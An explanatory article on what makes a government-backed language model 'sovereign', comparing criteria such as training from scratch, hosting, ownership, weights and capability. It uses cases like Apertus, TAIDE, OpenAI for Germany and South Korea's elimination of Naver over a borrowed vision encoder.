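# What makes a national language model "sovereign": training, hosting, ownership, weights or capability

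## National language models and how they are made and run

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest models, and since 2023 many other governments have backed models of their own, some built at home and some adapted or bought from abroad. A national language model is one that a government backs to serve a particular country. Its sponsors often call it "sovereign", which in the theory of states means having roughly supreme authority within a territory, but they apply the word to very different things.

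The label "sovereign" is applied to AI systems that are trained, hosted and owned in different ways. In Switzerland, two universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, trained Apertus from scratch on a Swiss machine, and CSCS (2026) presents it as a step towards "sovereign AI infrastructure". Taiwan's TAIDE began as Llama, a model published by the American company Meta, and a Taiwanese team trained it further on local government and media text. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, still counts it as sovereign AI. In Germany, the American company OpenAI (2025) announced a "sovereign" service for civil servants, due to start in 2026. It will run OpenAI's technology on Delos Cloud, which belongs to the German software company SAP and runs on Microsoft's technology. Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Emerging as a Core Driver of AI Technological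 Innovation* also lists Le Chat, the chatbot of the Paris company Mistral, which raised money with the French government's support and also has foreign investors.

It is hard to find a property that all four share. Requiring a model to be trained from scratch in its own country would exclude TAIDE and the OpenAI service. The first three run on domestic computers, but customers can install many of Mistral's models in any country. Requiring domestic ownership would exclude OpenAI, and Mistral would meet that test only to a degree. If performance were the test, OpenAI's model would qualify first, although it is the one its host country controls least.

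Germany also has a domestic candidate, Soofi S, developed by a German research consortium. *AI made in Germany* (2026), an article on the portal deutschland.de, presents it as a way to depend less on American providers. Germany thus uses the same vocabulary for buying from OpenAI and for reducing its dependence on it.

### From text to a running service

We can better understand these claims by following a model from its first data to its retirement and asking, at each stage, who controls it and what foreigners could refuse to supply.

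Makers begin by collecting text, mostly from the public web, and cutting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it in languages other than English. The Swiss team left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to older crawls. Much of the multilingual text came from FineWeb-2, a dataset published by the American company Hugging Face. Foreign publishers can block future crawls and foreign compilers can stop issuing datasets, but neither can take back text already stored in Switzerland. Foreign text also brings foreign assumptions. When a user asked a model from Taiwan's national academy for the date of National Day, it gave 1 October, which is China's. Chavez thinks training data from China probably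 made such mistakes worse.

Then the makers choose a design. Apertus is a Transformer, the standard type, and the larger of its two versions passes text through 80 layers of calculation. Most of the knowledge needed to design a model is public, so it is hard to withhold. The Swiss team's training code extends Megatron-LM, released by the American chip company Nvidia. Nvidia could stop maintaining it, but existing copies would still work. The makers also choose a tokenizer, the rule for cutting text into pieces. A tokenizer tuned to English breaks Korean into many more pieces than English, and customers pay by the piece. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, an article about the Korean company Naver's model, cites an experiment in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost 347% more to use in Korean than in English.

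Pre-training is the expensive part. The model starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights. A computer feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p approaches 0. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats these steps over trillions of tokens, using GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Apertus used up to 4,096 GPUs. A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion weights, took about 73 days on 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index maintained by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

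A foreign state that controls chip exports has real leverage over a country training its own model. In NVIDIA's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), finance chief Colette Kress explains that new American rules required licences to export the company's main AI chips to China, Vietnam and some countries in the Middle East. Refusing a licence stops the next delivery of chips, and with it the next large training run, but does not disable the chips a country already has.

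This process produces a set of files. The larger Apertus has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model, and everyone else has to ask someone who does. Possession of the weights is therefore a major issue in the argument about sovereignty. They are the most expensive product of the process but also the easiest to copy, and a supplier has no technical means of recalling a copy once it has left.

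A freshly pre-trained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, its makers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. The Swiss team used material in 149 languages. A country can also skip pre-training and fine-tune someone else's model on local text, which adjusts the weights and produces a derivative model. Taiwan budgeted $7.4 million for TAIDE, which is based on Meta's Llama. Meta cannot undo that work, but if it doesn't publish a successor to Llama, Taiwan must find another base or keep the one it has. Singapore's SEA-LION team has already switched bases, training its first version from scratch, then building the second on Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2.

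The maker also sets the terms on which others can use the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private and sells access. Meta publishes Llama's weights under a licence but keeps the training data private, which makes Llama an open-weight model. The Apertus team published the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data and copies saved midway through training, so outsiders can check or repeat the work. A licensor can attach conditions or offer the next version on worse terms. SK Telecom, which led the work on A.X K1, chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model, including for profit.

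Someone then has to host the model, which means running it on particular machines. The building, staff and underlying software can come from different countries. Delos Cloud has a German operator but uses Microsoft's platform, so Microsoft could withhold updates or support, and an American law covering what American companies do or hold abroad might apply to equipment in Germany. Other arrangements depend less on outsiders. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom runs Apertus on its own platform, which it calls sovereign (Swisscom, 2025). Asia Business Daily's *Naver Knocks on the 'Dream Market', Facing Off Against Big Tech* reported in July 2023 that Naver had offered to install the servers for its model inside the customer's data centre.

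The model must then run again for each answer. The program turns the user's text into tokens, calculates probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many customers use a model running on someone else's computers. Their software sends the question over the internet through an API, an interface between programs, and receives the reply. The operator can normally read what passes through. It can also slow, change or cut off the service within minutes, which gives a foreign supplier quicker power at this stage than at any other.

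Finally, models become outdated. CSCS and its partners released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, less than a year after the first version, and plan regular updates. A country that holds the weights can keep using an old version for as long as it likes, though it will fall behind, whereas the supplier of a closed service decides when to withdraw a model and what replaces it. Australia's national science agency warned of this risk in a report that Chavez quotes, saying that foreign models might become "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way".

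### Where the phrase came from

Jang (2025), in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, examined all 485 articles containing "sovereign AI" in a large news database and found the earliest on a Welsh news site on 22 February 2023. That article was quite possibly about *A New National Purpose*, in which Blair and Hague (2023) called on the same day for "sovereign general-purpose AI systems" to support British public services. The two former party leaders wanted the government itself to lead the development. Korea Economic Institute's *The Sovereign AI Debate and Prospects of “Korean” AI* dates the idea of "sovereign" AI about a year too late, crediting it to a speech by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in February 2024.

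Naver used the phrase to market its models. In May 2023 one of its executives, Sung Nako, told the Financial Times that "sovereign AI technology" would be "a massive business", as Verdict reported. Naver planned to build customised models for countries in the Arab world and elsewhere. On 30 June it announced that its cloud division would help to secure "AI sovereignty" for Korea. The company's own definition, in the Futurium article, is that a country or company should fully own and control its data under its own policy. By April 2025 Naver was emphasising where the technology comes from, a definition that suits it well because it develops its own models. The cloud division's chief, Yoo Won Kim, called it absurd to label imported technology sovereign, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO*.

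Nvidia's account of sovereignty serves its commercial interest, since it treats a country as sovereign if it has a domestic data centre full of Nvidia chips. On the earnings call of 21 November 2023, Kress said that countries were recognising the need for "sovereign AI infrastructure" and valued the market at several billion dollars over the next few years. Earlier on the call, she had described the American export licences for those chips. In February 2024, Huang told governments at a summit in Dubai that every country must "own the production of their own intelligence". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes Nvidia's sovereign AI work with more than ten countries, from India to Denmark, and a Sovereign AI Summit at its annual conference. Jang found that news coverage celebrated the autonomy and mostly left out the dependence on American chips, software and licences.

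Some of the confusion about sovereign AI comes from older, related terms. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), following Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, distinguishes sovereign AI from data sovereignty, which concerns whose law governs personal and government data, and from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who has access to it. By these definitions, OpenAI for Germany mainly offers data and cloud sovereignty.

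Governments soon used the phrase for their own programmes. South Korea's science ministry funds a Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, which produced A.X K1, and in April 2026 Britain set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to invest in domestic companies. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. About a third make or adapt models, and most of the others build data centres and supercomputers.

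Those totals depend on what CNAS counts. Its working definition of a project is "a government-backed AI initiative tied explicitly to national strategic interests", with material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes the United States and China. It also excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial access, even to a model fine-tuned for the purpose, if they add little to domestic capability. OpenAI for Germany, as announced, would probably be excluded for that reason. Computing projects must have their machines in the country or region, but model projects need not, so a government could fund a model, run it abroad and still appear in the index. Projects can also have foreign partners, and more than three-fifths disclose at least one. The index is useful for measuring how much governments are doing in the name of sovereignty,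 but it doesn't establish whether a particular model is sovereign.

### Five criteria and a test

The stages of a model's life suggest five criteria that a definition might use:

1. Training: a model is sovereign if people and institutions in the country trained it themselves, on the strictest reading from scratch.
2. Operation: it is sovereign if it runs on machines under the country's control and law, where no outsider can switch it off.
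3. Ownership: it is sovereign if the company or institution that makes it has domestic owners.
4. Weights: it is sovereign if someone in the country holds a copy of the weights and may lawfully run and change it.
5. Capability: it is sovereign only if it also performs well enough to take the place of the foreign models that people would otherwise use.

One way to compare what these secure is to ask what the country could still do with the model if foreign suppliers and governments refused all further cooperation tomorrow. This withdrawal test reflects a real fear, as CNAS reports that more countries are training models without building on a foreign one because they worry about losing access to foreign providers.

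The effects of a complete cut-off would change over time. On the first day, little would change in Taiwan, which has TAIDE's weights and a national computing centre to run them on. Some years later, the chips would be wearing out and there would be no new Llama to build on. German civil servants could lose OpenAI's updates at once, and whether the installed service kept working would depend on the contracts and technical arrangements between OpenAI, Microsoft and Delos Cloud. The test is deliberately harsh, and a complete cut-off may be very unlikely. A government could reasonably accept a poor result for a tool that drafts press releases but not for one that helps run the tax office.

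## What sovereignty means, for a state and for a model

Sovereignty is usually defined as "supreme authority within a territory" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sovereignty*). Authority is the right to give orders and be obeyed, and it rests on a recognised source, nowadays usually a body of law. Power is only the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not. The two can exist separately, as with a smuggler who runs a border town without any right to do so, or a government in exile that can enforce very few of its orders.

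Every state already has the right to make decisions about AI. It may ban a foreign chatbot, tax it or forbid its ministries to use it, even if it has no data centres of its own. But most countries lack the ability to carry out some decisions, such as a decision to run a good model when nobody abroad will sell them one. If sovereignty were only a right, a sovereign AI programme would have nothing to achieve. *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries* (Belli, 2025) includes both the right and the ability, defining AI sovereignty as the "prerogative and capacity" of states to understand, develop and regulate AI systems.

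Theorists also disagree about whether sovereignty comes in degrees. Alan James, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a state either has it or does not. Even so, an authority can be supreme over some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union, for example, control their own defence but not their currency. Similarly, a country could decide where a model runs but have no say in whether it gets a successor.

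### Krasner's four kinds

The political scientist Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, restates a division he had made in his 1999 book *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy*. People use the word for four different things, and a state can have one without the others:

- **International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states as a body that can make treaties. Zaire kept it through the 1990s although its government had little effective control of the country.
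- **Westphalian sovereignty** is the absence of any outside authority within the state. The eastern European states of the Cold War had recognition but lacked this, because the Soviet Union had imposed their regimes. (Krasner came to prefer the name "Vattelian", after the Swiss jurist who set out the principle in the eighteenth century, because the 1648 Peace of Westphalia had almost nothing to do with it.)
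- **Domestic sovereignty** is an accepted authority inside the state that can actually regulate what people do. France had too little of it in 1572, when religious rioters in Paris almost killed Jean Bodin, who went on to write the classic defence of a strong sovereign.
- **Interdependence sovereignty** is control over what crosses the border. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its borders, even if no foreign power was trying to run its government.

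States also trade away sovereignty on purpose. EU members gave up some Westphalian sovereignty when they used their power to make treaties to set up a court with authority over them all. Krasner distinguishes such contracts, which leave at least one party better off and none worse off, from coercion, in which a stronger state makes a weaker one worse off. Germany likewise exercised its sovereignty when it freely chose OpenAI's service for its civil servants. But a country that comes to rely on a foreign supplier gives that supplier's government something to threaten it with, so a freely signed contract can make later coercion easier.

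*Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) applies three of the four kinds of sovereignty to AI, leaving out legal recognition. A country has Westphalian sovereignty if its AI use, infrastructure and policy are independent of outsiders. It has domestic sovereignty if it can carry out its own AI laws, and interdependence sovereignty if it controls the data, computing and capital that cross its borders.

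Huynh uses the scheme to explain how the European Union and Malaysia can invoke AI sovereignty for nearly opposite policies. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would restrict foreign cloud providers from sensitive work, with four levels of increasingly strict requirements. These restrictions would add to Westphalian sovereignty, because American law can compel American providers to disclose data they hold anywhere in the world, and Chinese law obliges Chinese firms to help state intelligence. They would also mean higher costs and, for now, weaker services. Malaysia instead hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba. This gives it an alternative if either superpower threatens to cut it off, but exposes data in Malaysia to American and Chinese law. Huynh suggests that Malaysia may have accepted that exposure knowingly.

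Huynh uses India as an example of weak domestic sovereignty. In February 2026, the Indian government required large platforms to use automated tools against unlawful material. In July, the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements directing Indian users to child sexual abuse material. India had the right to forbid the advertisements, but Instagram's owner, Meta, ran the system that screened them.

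The scheme explains how one word came to cover such different policies, though it fits Krasner only loosely. Two rival suppliers give Malaysia a backup and a better bargaining position, but not interdependence sovereignty, which Krasner defines as control over movement across a border. A supplier that cuts a country off doesn't breach its Westphalian sovereignty in Krasner's sense either, because a company that stops selling isn't exercising authority inside the country. An American court order for data stored in Kuala Lumpur comes much closer to a breach. Governments that want national models often fear both foreign law and foreign refusal to supply them, but only foreign law threatens sovereignty as political theorists use the word. Refusal to supply is a problem of dependence, which the withdrawal test measures.

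### What "sovereign model" is short for

None of these senses can apply to a model itself. A model is a set of files. It governs no territory and nobody owes it obedience. A chatbot that really answered to no higher authority would be a safety problem, and no government is paying for one. The phrase is shorthand for a relation between the model and other parties:

> A holder can take a decision about the model, and a named outsider cannot prevent it.

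The holder might be a state, a people or a company. The decision might be to run the model, change it, stop it or rebuild it. "Can" has to include both the right and the means, because a right to run a model is little use to a country with no computers. "Cannot prevent" needs a limit, because a large enough army can prevent almost anything. It is most useful if it covers only ordinary ways of stopping someone, such as refusing service, revoking a licence, getting a court order or withholding chips.

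Taiwan's sovereignty over TAIDE, its adaptation of Meta's Llama, depends on the decision and the outsider in question. The Taiwanese state can keep running the present version without Meta's consent, because it has the weights and machines to run them on. It is not sovereign over the decision to build the next TAIDE on a newer Llama, because Meta need not publish one. The American government can block new chips, so Taiwan's sovereignty over running the present version is secure against that government only as long as its present chips last.

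OpenAI's service for Germany does worse, though it doesn't fail on every decision. If a German ministry is the holder and OpenAI is the outsider, the ministry can decide which staff use the service and for what, and it can stop using it. But it can't retrain the model as it likes without the weights, and it may not be able to keep the service running against OpenAI's wishes. Calling the service "sovereign" is therefore true of several decisions and false or doubtful of others, and a buyer can't tell which from the word alone.

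Advocates of openness tend to overlook the question of who can stop a model from being used. Because the weights of Apertus are public, Switzerland can't stop anyone abroad from running it. A maker that keeps its weights private can withdraw the model everywhere, which is what its foreign customers worry about.

### Five definitions compared

Most published definitions leave part of this relation unspecified. Nvidia's comes from Lee's February 2024 post on the company blog, *What Is Sovereign AI?* Belli and Gaspar wrote the definition in *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (2025) for a coalition within the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives another in *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), written with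 the consultants Bain & Company, is mainly about investment, and IBM's *What is AI sovereignty?* is for business customers.

| Source | Holder | Decision | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, for Nvidia | A nation | Produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks" | None |
| Belli and Gaspar | A country | Understand, develop and regulate AI systems | None in the definition; foreign vendors in the commentary |
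| Stanford HAI | A country | Choose its dependencies and, if necessary, change them | Whoever might otherwise impose them |
| World Economic Forum | "Economies" | Shape, deploy and govern AI ecosystems by their own values | None; foreigners appear as trusted partners |
| IBM | An organisation | Keep control of its technology and data, and prove that it has done so | None; regulators appear as the people who want proof |

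The definitions assign sovereignty to different kinds of holder. An economy can't make decisions, and it includes the local branches of foreign companies. On IBM's definition, an American bank in Frankfurt could have AI sovereignty while the German state had none. In the Atlantic Council brief *Sovereign remedies*, Ray (2025) reserves the word for states, arguing that sovereignty organises states and not individuals or communities. Others apply it more widely. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, attributes the capacity to "states and societies" in *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An Internet Governance Forum workshop, *AI Sovereignty for Whom?* (2025), offered "Large Platforms, States or People" as possible holders.

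The state is the obvious holder of sovereignty over a national language model, because it pays for the model and can make the rules. But state control can leave out communities within the country. Stanford HAI mentions Māori data governance, which treats data as a collective asset under the community's guardianship, to be used with its consent. If New Zealand's government trained a model on Māori texts without that consent, the community would have no say even if the government relied on no foreign supplier.

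The verbs matter as much. Nvidia's definition uses "produce", and merely running an imported model wouldn't meet that standard. Belli's original 2023 wording was "understand, muster and develop", but the later version replaces "muster" with "regulate", which every state already has the right to do. That makes the definition easier to meet on paper, although Belli and Gaspar intend something demanding. They list eight things a country has to attend to, including data, models, computing, electricity, internet access and skills, and call them all equally important. The list fairly describes what a country needs to do well at AI, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to call a particular model sovereign.

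The outsider column is the emptiest, and a seller has a reason to leave it empty. If it listed Nvidia, a country that depends on the company for its chips would no longer qualify. Nvidia's conditions are about location. NVIDIA's *Building Sovereign AI Models* allows a country to build a model from scratch or fine-tune an open one, but requires all the infrastructure to be within national borders. Belli and Gaspar, with Nvidia and the software company Oracle in mind, call it "rather naïve" to reduce AI sovereignty to buying hardware and software from a foreign vendor, especially if the purchase creates a dependency on that vendor.

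Like sellers, Ray doesn't specify who must control a sovereign AI. Ray defines it as AI whose inputs comply with a state's laws and institutions and whose outputs are secure, relevant and valuable to the state's economy. A wholly foreign product could meet those conditions, even if its maker could withdraw it at any time.

### Harder and softer notions

Stanford HAI compares defining AI sovereignty to nailing jelly to a wall. The term is hard to define partly because the vocabulary comes from earlier debates about internet and data sovereignty, which never produced an agreed meaning either, and partly because governments that use it disagree about how much independence they want. On a "harder" definition, a country is sovereign only if everything in its AI system, from the chips up, is domestic. On a "softer" one, it needs only strategic autonomy, meaning some control over what it depends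 on and some leverage over its suppliers.

Both notions have an obvious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. Few countries could afford the harder one, and the softer one, though affordable, may create a false sense of security because the vendors keep the strategic leverage. A government can negotiate data protection clauses, audit rights and a local operator, and feel it has a good deal of control, while the supplier can still decline to renew the contract.

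The institute advises asking why a country wants to reduce a dependency, and at which layer of the technology, instead of how much control it has in general. "Compute sovereignty" alone could refer to the law that applies to a data centre, the nationality of the firm that owns it or that of the chip supplier. The most common goals are national security, economic competitiveness, regulatory oversight and AI that reflects local language and values, and a policy that serves one can harm another. For example, a rule that data must stay in the country may strengthen the regulator but hold back research with foreign partners.

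Which layer matters depends on the state's goal. If Taiwan wants a chatbot that gets the date of National Day right, the layer that matters is the model, and fine-tuning a foreign one may be enough. If it wants to keep hospitals running through a blockade, even a model with a perfect grasp of local language and etiquette is useless without domestic machines and electricity to run it. But choosing a goal and a layer still leaves open which outsider the state wants protection from. A domestic data centre full of American chips protects well against a cut submarine cable but poorly against a long American export ban.

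### Is the word too vague to use?

The term covers opposite policies, which could be a reason to drop it as too vague. Huynh comes close to saying so, complaining that undefined AI sovereignty will go on "meaning little enough to justify almost anything". Stanford HAI points out that in the earlier debates the vagueness helped politicians gather broad support for their plans, but also gave authoritarian governments a respectable vocabulary for censorship and surveillance.

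In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts, such as democracy and art, "essentially contested". People disagree about how to apply them, with good reasons on each side, and never settle the matter. Gallie held that they are still arguing about the same thing, because they trace it back to an example whose authority they all accept. A contested word can therefore have clear cases. Sovereignty has a similar common thread, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most definitions since early modern times are variants of supreme authority within a territory, though scholars have doubted that any stable notion exists.

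Some cases of "sovereign" AI are clear. Switzerland's use of Apertus, which Swiss institutions trained and run on Swiss machines, satisfies all five definitions in the table reasonably well. A ministry that relies on a single foreign service for all its work, and has nothing to replace it with, satisfies none. For cases in between, the definitions give different results. An office with a ChatGPT subscription that it could swap for a rival's within a week fails Nvidia's test, because it produces no AI itself, but it might pass a test based on the ability to choose and change dependencies.

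So the word isn't meaningless, but Gallie's defence applies only to people who are trying to get a concept right. A company that defines sovereignty as whatever it sells isn't trying to do that, and the existence of clear cases doesn't oblige it to. Buyers protect themselves better by asking who holds sovereignty, over which decision and against which outsider, than by waiting for everyone to agree on a definition.

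### Agency, choice or autonomy instead

National AI can be discussed without the word "sovereign". Nvidia's later post, *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, covers much the same ground as Lee's, often in the same sentences, and never uses the word, though perhaps not deliberately.

"Agency" is the most popular replacement for "sovereignty". *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo on a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held in June 2026, suggests "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its national interests. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, keeps the word "sovereignty" but redefines it as "agency and choice", which a state can have more or less of. In the foreword, Tony Blair urges leaders not to try to own every model and data centre.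 Three years earlier, he and William Hague had wanted the British government to lead the development of its own sovereign systems.

There is a good case for defining sovereignty as agency rather than supremacy. Supremacy is an odd thing to promise over a technology whose chips, software and engineers come from all over the world. Agency comes in degrees and lets a country cooperate with others without embarrassment. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) describes sovereignty as "agency under constraint", which depends on whether a state can still make choices that matter, such as switching providers, imposing conditions or adapting the technology. Belli nevertheless wants to keep the word "sovereignty", because dropping it would ignore legitimate concerns about dependency, control and who gets the value.

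In the Fortune article *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, Gordon (2026) suggests that sovereignty may be less about control than about choice, since countries can get models, chips and computing from different sources and add something local. An Arabic-language model launched in September 2026 by Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, fits this description. The Chinese developer MiniMax built the model.

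A country that can choose among three American suppliers loses that choice if the American government gives all three the same order. The Stanford FSI memo reports that people abroad worried about this when the United States blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, because they saw Washington as having a "kill switch". Choice protects a country if the options are under different governments, as Malaysia's are, or if one is a copy it already holds. The word "sovereignty" at least suggests that somebody else might want to overrule the holder, which neither "choice" nor "agency" does.

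"Autonomy" is a closer term. Krasner uses it for the absence of external authority within a state's borders, which is the Westphalian idea of sovereignty. But engineers already call an AI system autonomous when it acts without human supervision, so the term could be misunderstood, as could "AI agency". It might be easier to say that Taiwan can go on running TAIDE even if Meta objects, which is longer than "sovereign" but can be checked.

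## Control over training: must the model be built from scratch?

South Korea's science ministry would not count TAIDE as sovereign, even if Taiwan can keep running it safely, because the ministry supports only models whose makers trained the weights themselves. It applies this criterion strictly. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, from its national competition for using foreign components.

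### What a maker can borrow

Nobody builds a language model without any outside help, because that would mean giving up the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A developer can borrow an architecture (the number of layers and how they connect), training code, data or weights.

A model is usually said to be built "from scratch" if its maker starts with fresh random weights, which engineers call initialising the weights, and then trains it, even if the architecture, code and data are borrowed. Weights are treated differently because they are the result of training, so a team that copies them also gets anything undesirable that the training produced. Copying only the architecture still leaves a team with all the training to do, since a model with random weights produces gibberish.

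| What the maker takes from others | What it trains itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and some of the data | All the weights | Apertus |
| An architecture, with few changes | All the weights | Some entries in South Korea's competition |
| One or more trained components | The rest of the model | Naver's HyperCLOVA X 32B Think |
| A complete trained model | Adjustments to it, with a large body of new text | TAIDE |
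| A complete trained model | Adjustments to it, with a smaller set of worked problems | K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates |

The South Korean ministry's call for proposals asked for "a domestically developed model that carries out everything from model design to pre-training" and excluded derivatives of overseas models, according to Digital Today.

Japan's NEDO, a state agency that funds new technology, uses a looser definition of a "domestic foundation model" in the rules of a prize for AI applications. The developer must be registered in Japan and do development work there, but it may train a model from scratch, give further training to an existing model from any country, or fine-tune a domestic one. NEDO also funds further training of existing foreign models. In NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*, the Japanese company Asilla plans to continue the pre-training of Alibaba's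 Qwen3.5 models on material from 8 million security-camera recordings. The resulting model could count as domestic in Japan but as a foreign derivative in South Korea.

### Naver and the borrowed encoder

Fifteen consortiums had applied to the South Korean competition by July 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. The ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage.

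When the five presented their models on 30 December, only Naver's could handle images and sound as well as text. Such a model needs encoders, smaller networks that turn images and sound into numbers the language model can process alongside text. Naver had taken its vision encoder from Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outsiders compared the two encoders' weights and found them very similar, and Naver acknowledged that it had used Qwen's.

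In The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, Naver said it had chosen a standard, well-tested vision encoder to make the whole model more stable, and that it could later substitute its own vision technology. It compared the language model to the brain and the encoder to the optic nerve. Critics replied that the encoder also picks out what matters in an image, which is partly the brain's job. Industry sources told the newspaper that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's weights. That looks too high, since it would mean nearly 4 billion weights, and the vision encoder Naver later built has 637 million.

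In the same article, a ministry official admitted that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. About a week later, on 15 January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver for failing to meet the requirement.

Naver would have advanced on points alone, because the original plan was to drop one team and NC AI scored lowest. The ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to an assessment by ten outside experts and 25 to trials by 49 users from the AI industry. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG AI Research came first with 90.2 and that the five teams averaged 79.7.

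The ministry assessed independence from three perspectives, according to Digital Today. Technically, a team could use proven open-source work but had to initialise the weights and train them itself. As a matter of policy, it had to be able to develop and control the model in any situation, without outside interference. Ethically, it had to respect licences and disclose what it had used. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation... "Independence" to Be Scrutinized Further* (2026) reports that evaluators criticised Upstage and SK Telecom for incomplete references to open-source work, but that the ministry did not treat this as disqualifying.

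Naver failed on the technical point. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the briefing that Naver's technical report described using an open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Ryu accepted that the licence was not a problem. The ministry wanted teams to do their own training instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience", according to the translated transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026).

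Naver had meanwhile told the ministry in writing that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a small part. Ryu said the explanation came too late to affect the evaluation, and that Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand. Naver accepted the decision and declined to apply for the place that the ministry then reopened.

### Was the encoder frozen?

Press accounts of the case disagree about basic facts. Several call the Chinese model "Qwen 2.4", but Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), names Qwen2.5-VL as the source of the encoder's architecture. The documentation page *hyperclovax_vision_v2* for vLLM, a program that runs models, also gives Qwen2.5. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* calls Naver's entry "32B Sync" instead of "32B Think".

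A more important disagreement is over the word "frozen", which officials used repeatedly. Engineers freeze part of a model when they leave its weights unchanged while training the rest. Naver's report states that the vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean landmarks, objects and printed text. By that account, the ministry was wrong about the vision encoder, but it was right about the audio encoder in a smaller sister model. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a borrowed audio encoder, derived from OpenAI's Whisper, that Naver kept frozen, along with a borrowed tool for turning images into tokens.

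The ministry's written standard would probably have excluded Naver anyway, because it requires initialised weights, which means starting from random numbers rather than adjusting Alibaba's weights. But officials also said the problem was using the weights "as-is", without updating them. That implies a laxer standard, which a borrowed encoder might meet after enough retraining. A company planning its next model would need to know which standard applied.

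Naver built most of its model itself. It pre-trained the main network, which has 72 layers, in four stages, the first on 6 trillion tokens of mainly Korean and English text. The questions at the ministry's briefing were about encoders, but Naver borrowed elsewhere too. It adapted its tokenizer from one of OpenAI's, replacing the rules for Korean. It also fine-tuned another Qwen model to grade Korean documents and used the grades to decide which were good enough to train on, so a Chinese model helped select the Korean text for the whole system.

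### The promised scale

Ryu promised clearer rules for the second round, including "differentiated scoring depending on the degree of direct training". A graded score makes sense in principle, because a borrowed encoder is a much smaller dependency than a borrowed model. Later that month, a senior official said teams could use open models if they showed development skills of their own, for example with pre-training logs, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*. The article also quotes an unnamed industry representative who thought all five original teams had started from Chinese architectures.

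The second round began before the ministry had published detailed criteria. A participant complained to Digital Today that this made it hard to set a direction for development. The government consulted the teams and then published a scheme with the same three broad parts as before. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) lists no score for the degree of direct training among the scheme's components. According to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026), the ten experts instead checked for a minimum standard of independence alongside their scoring.

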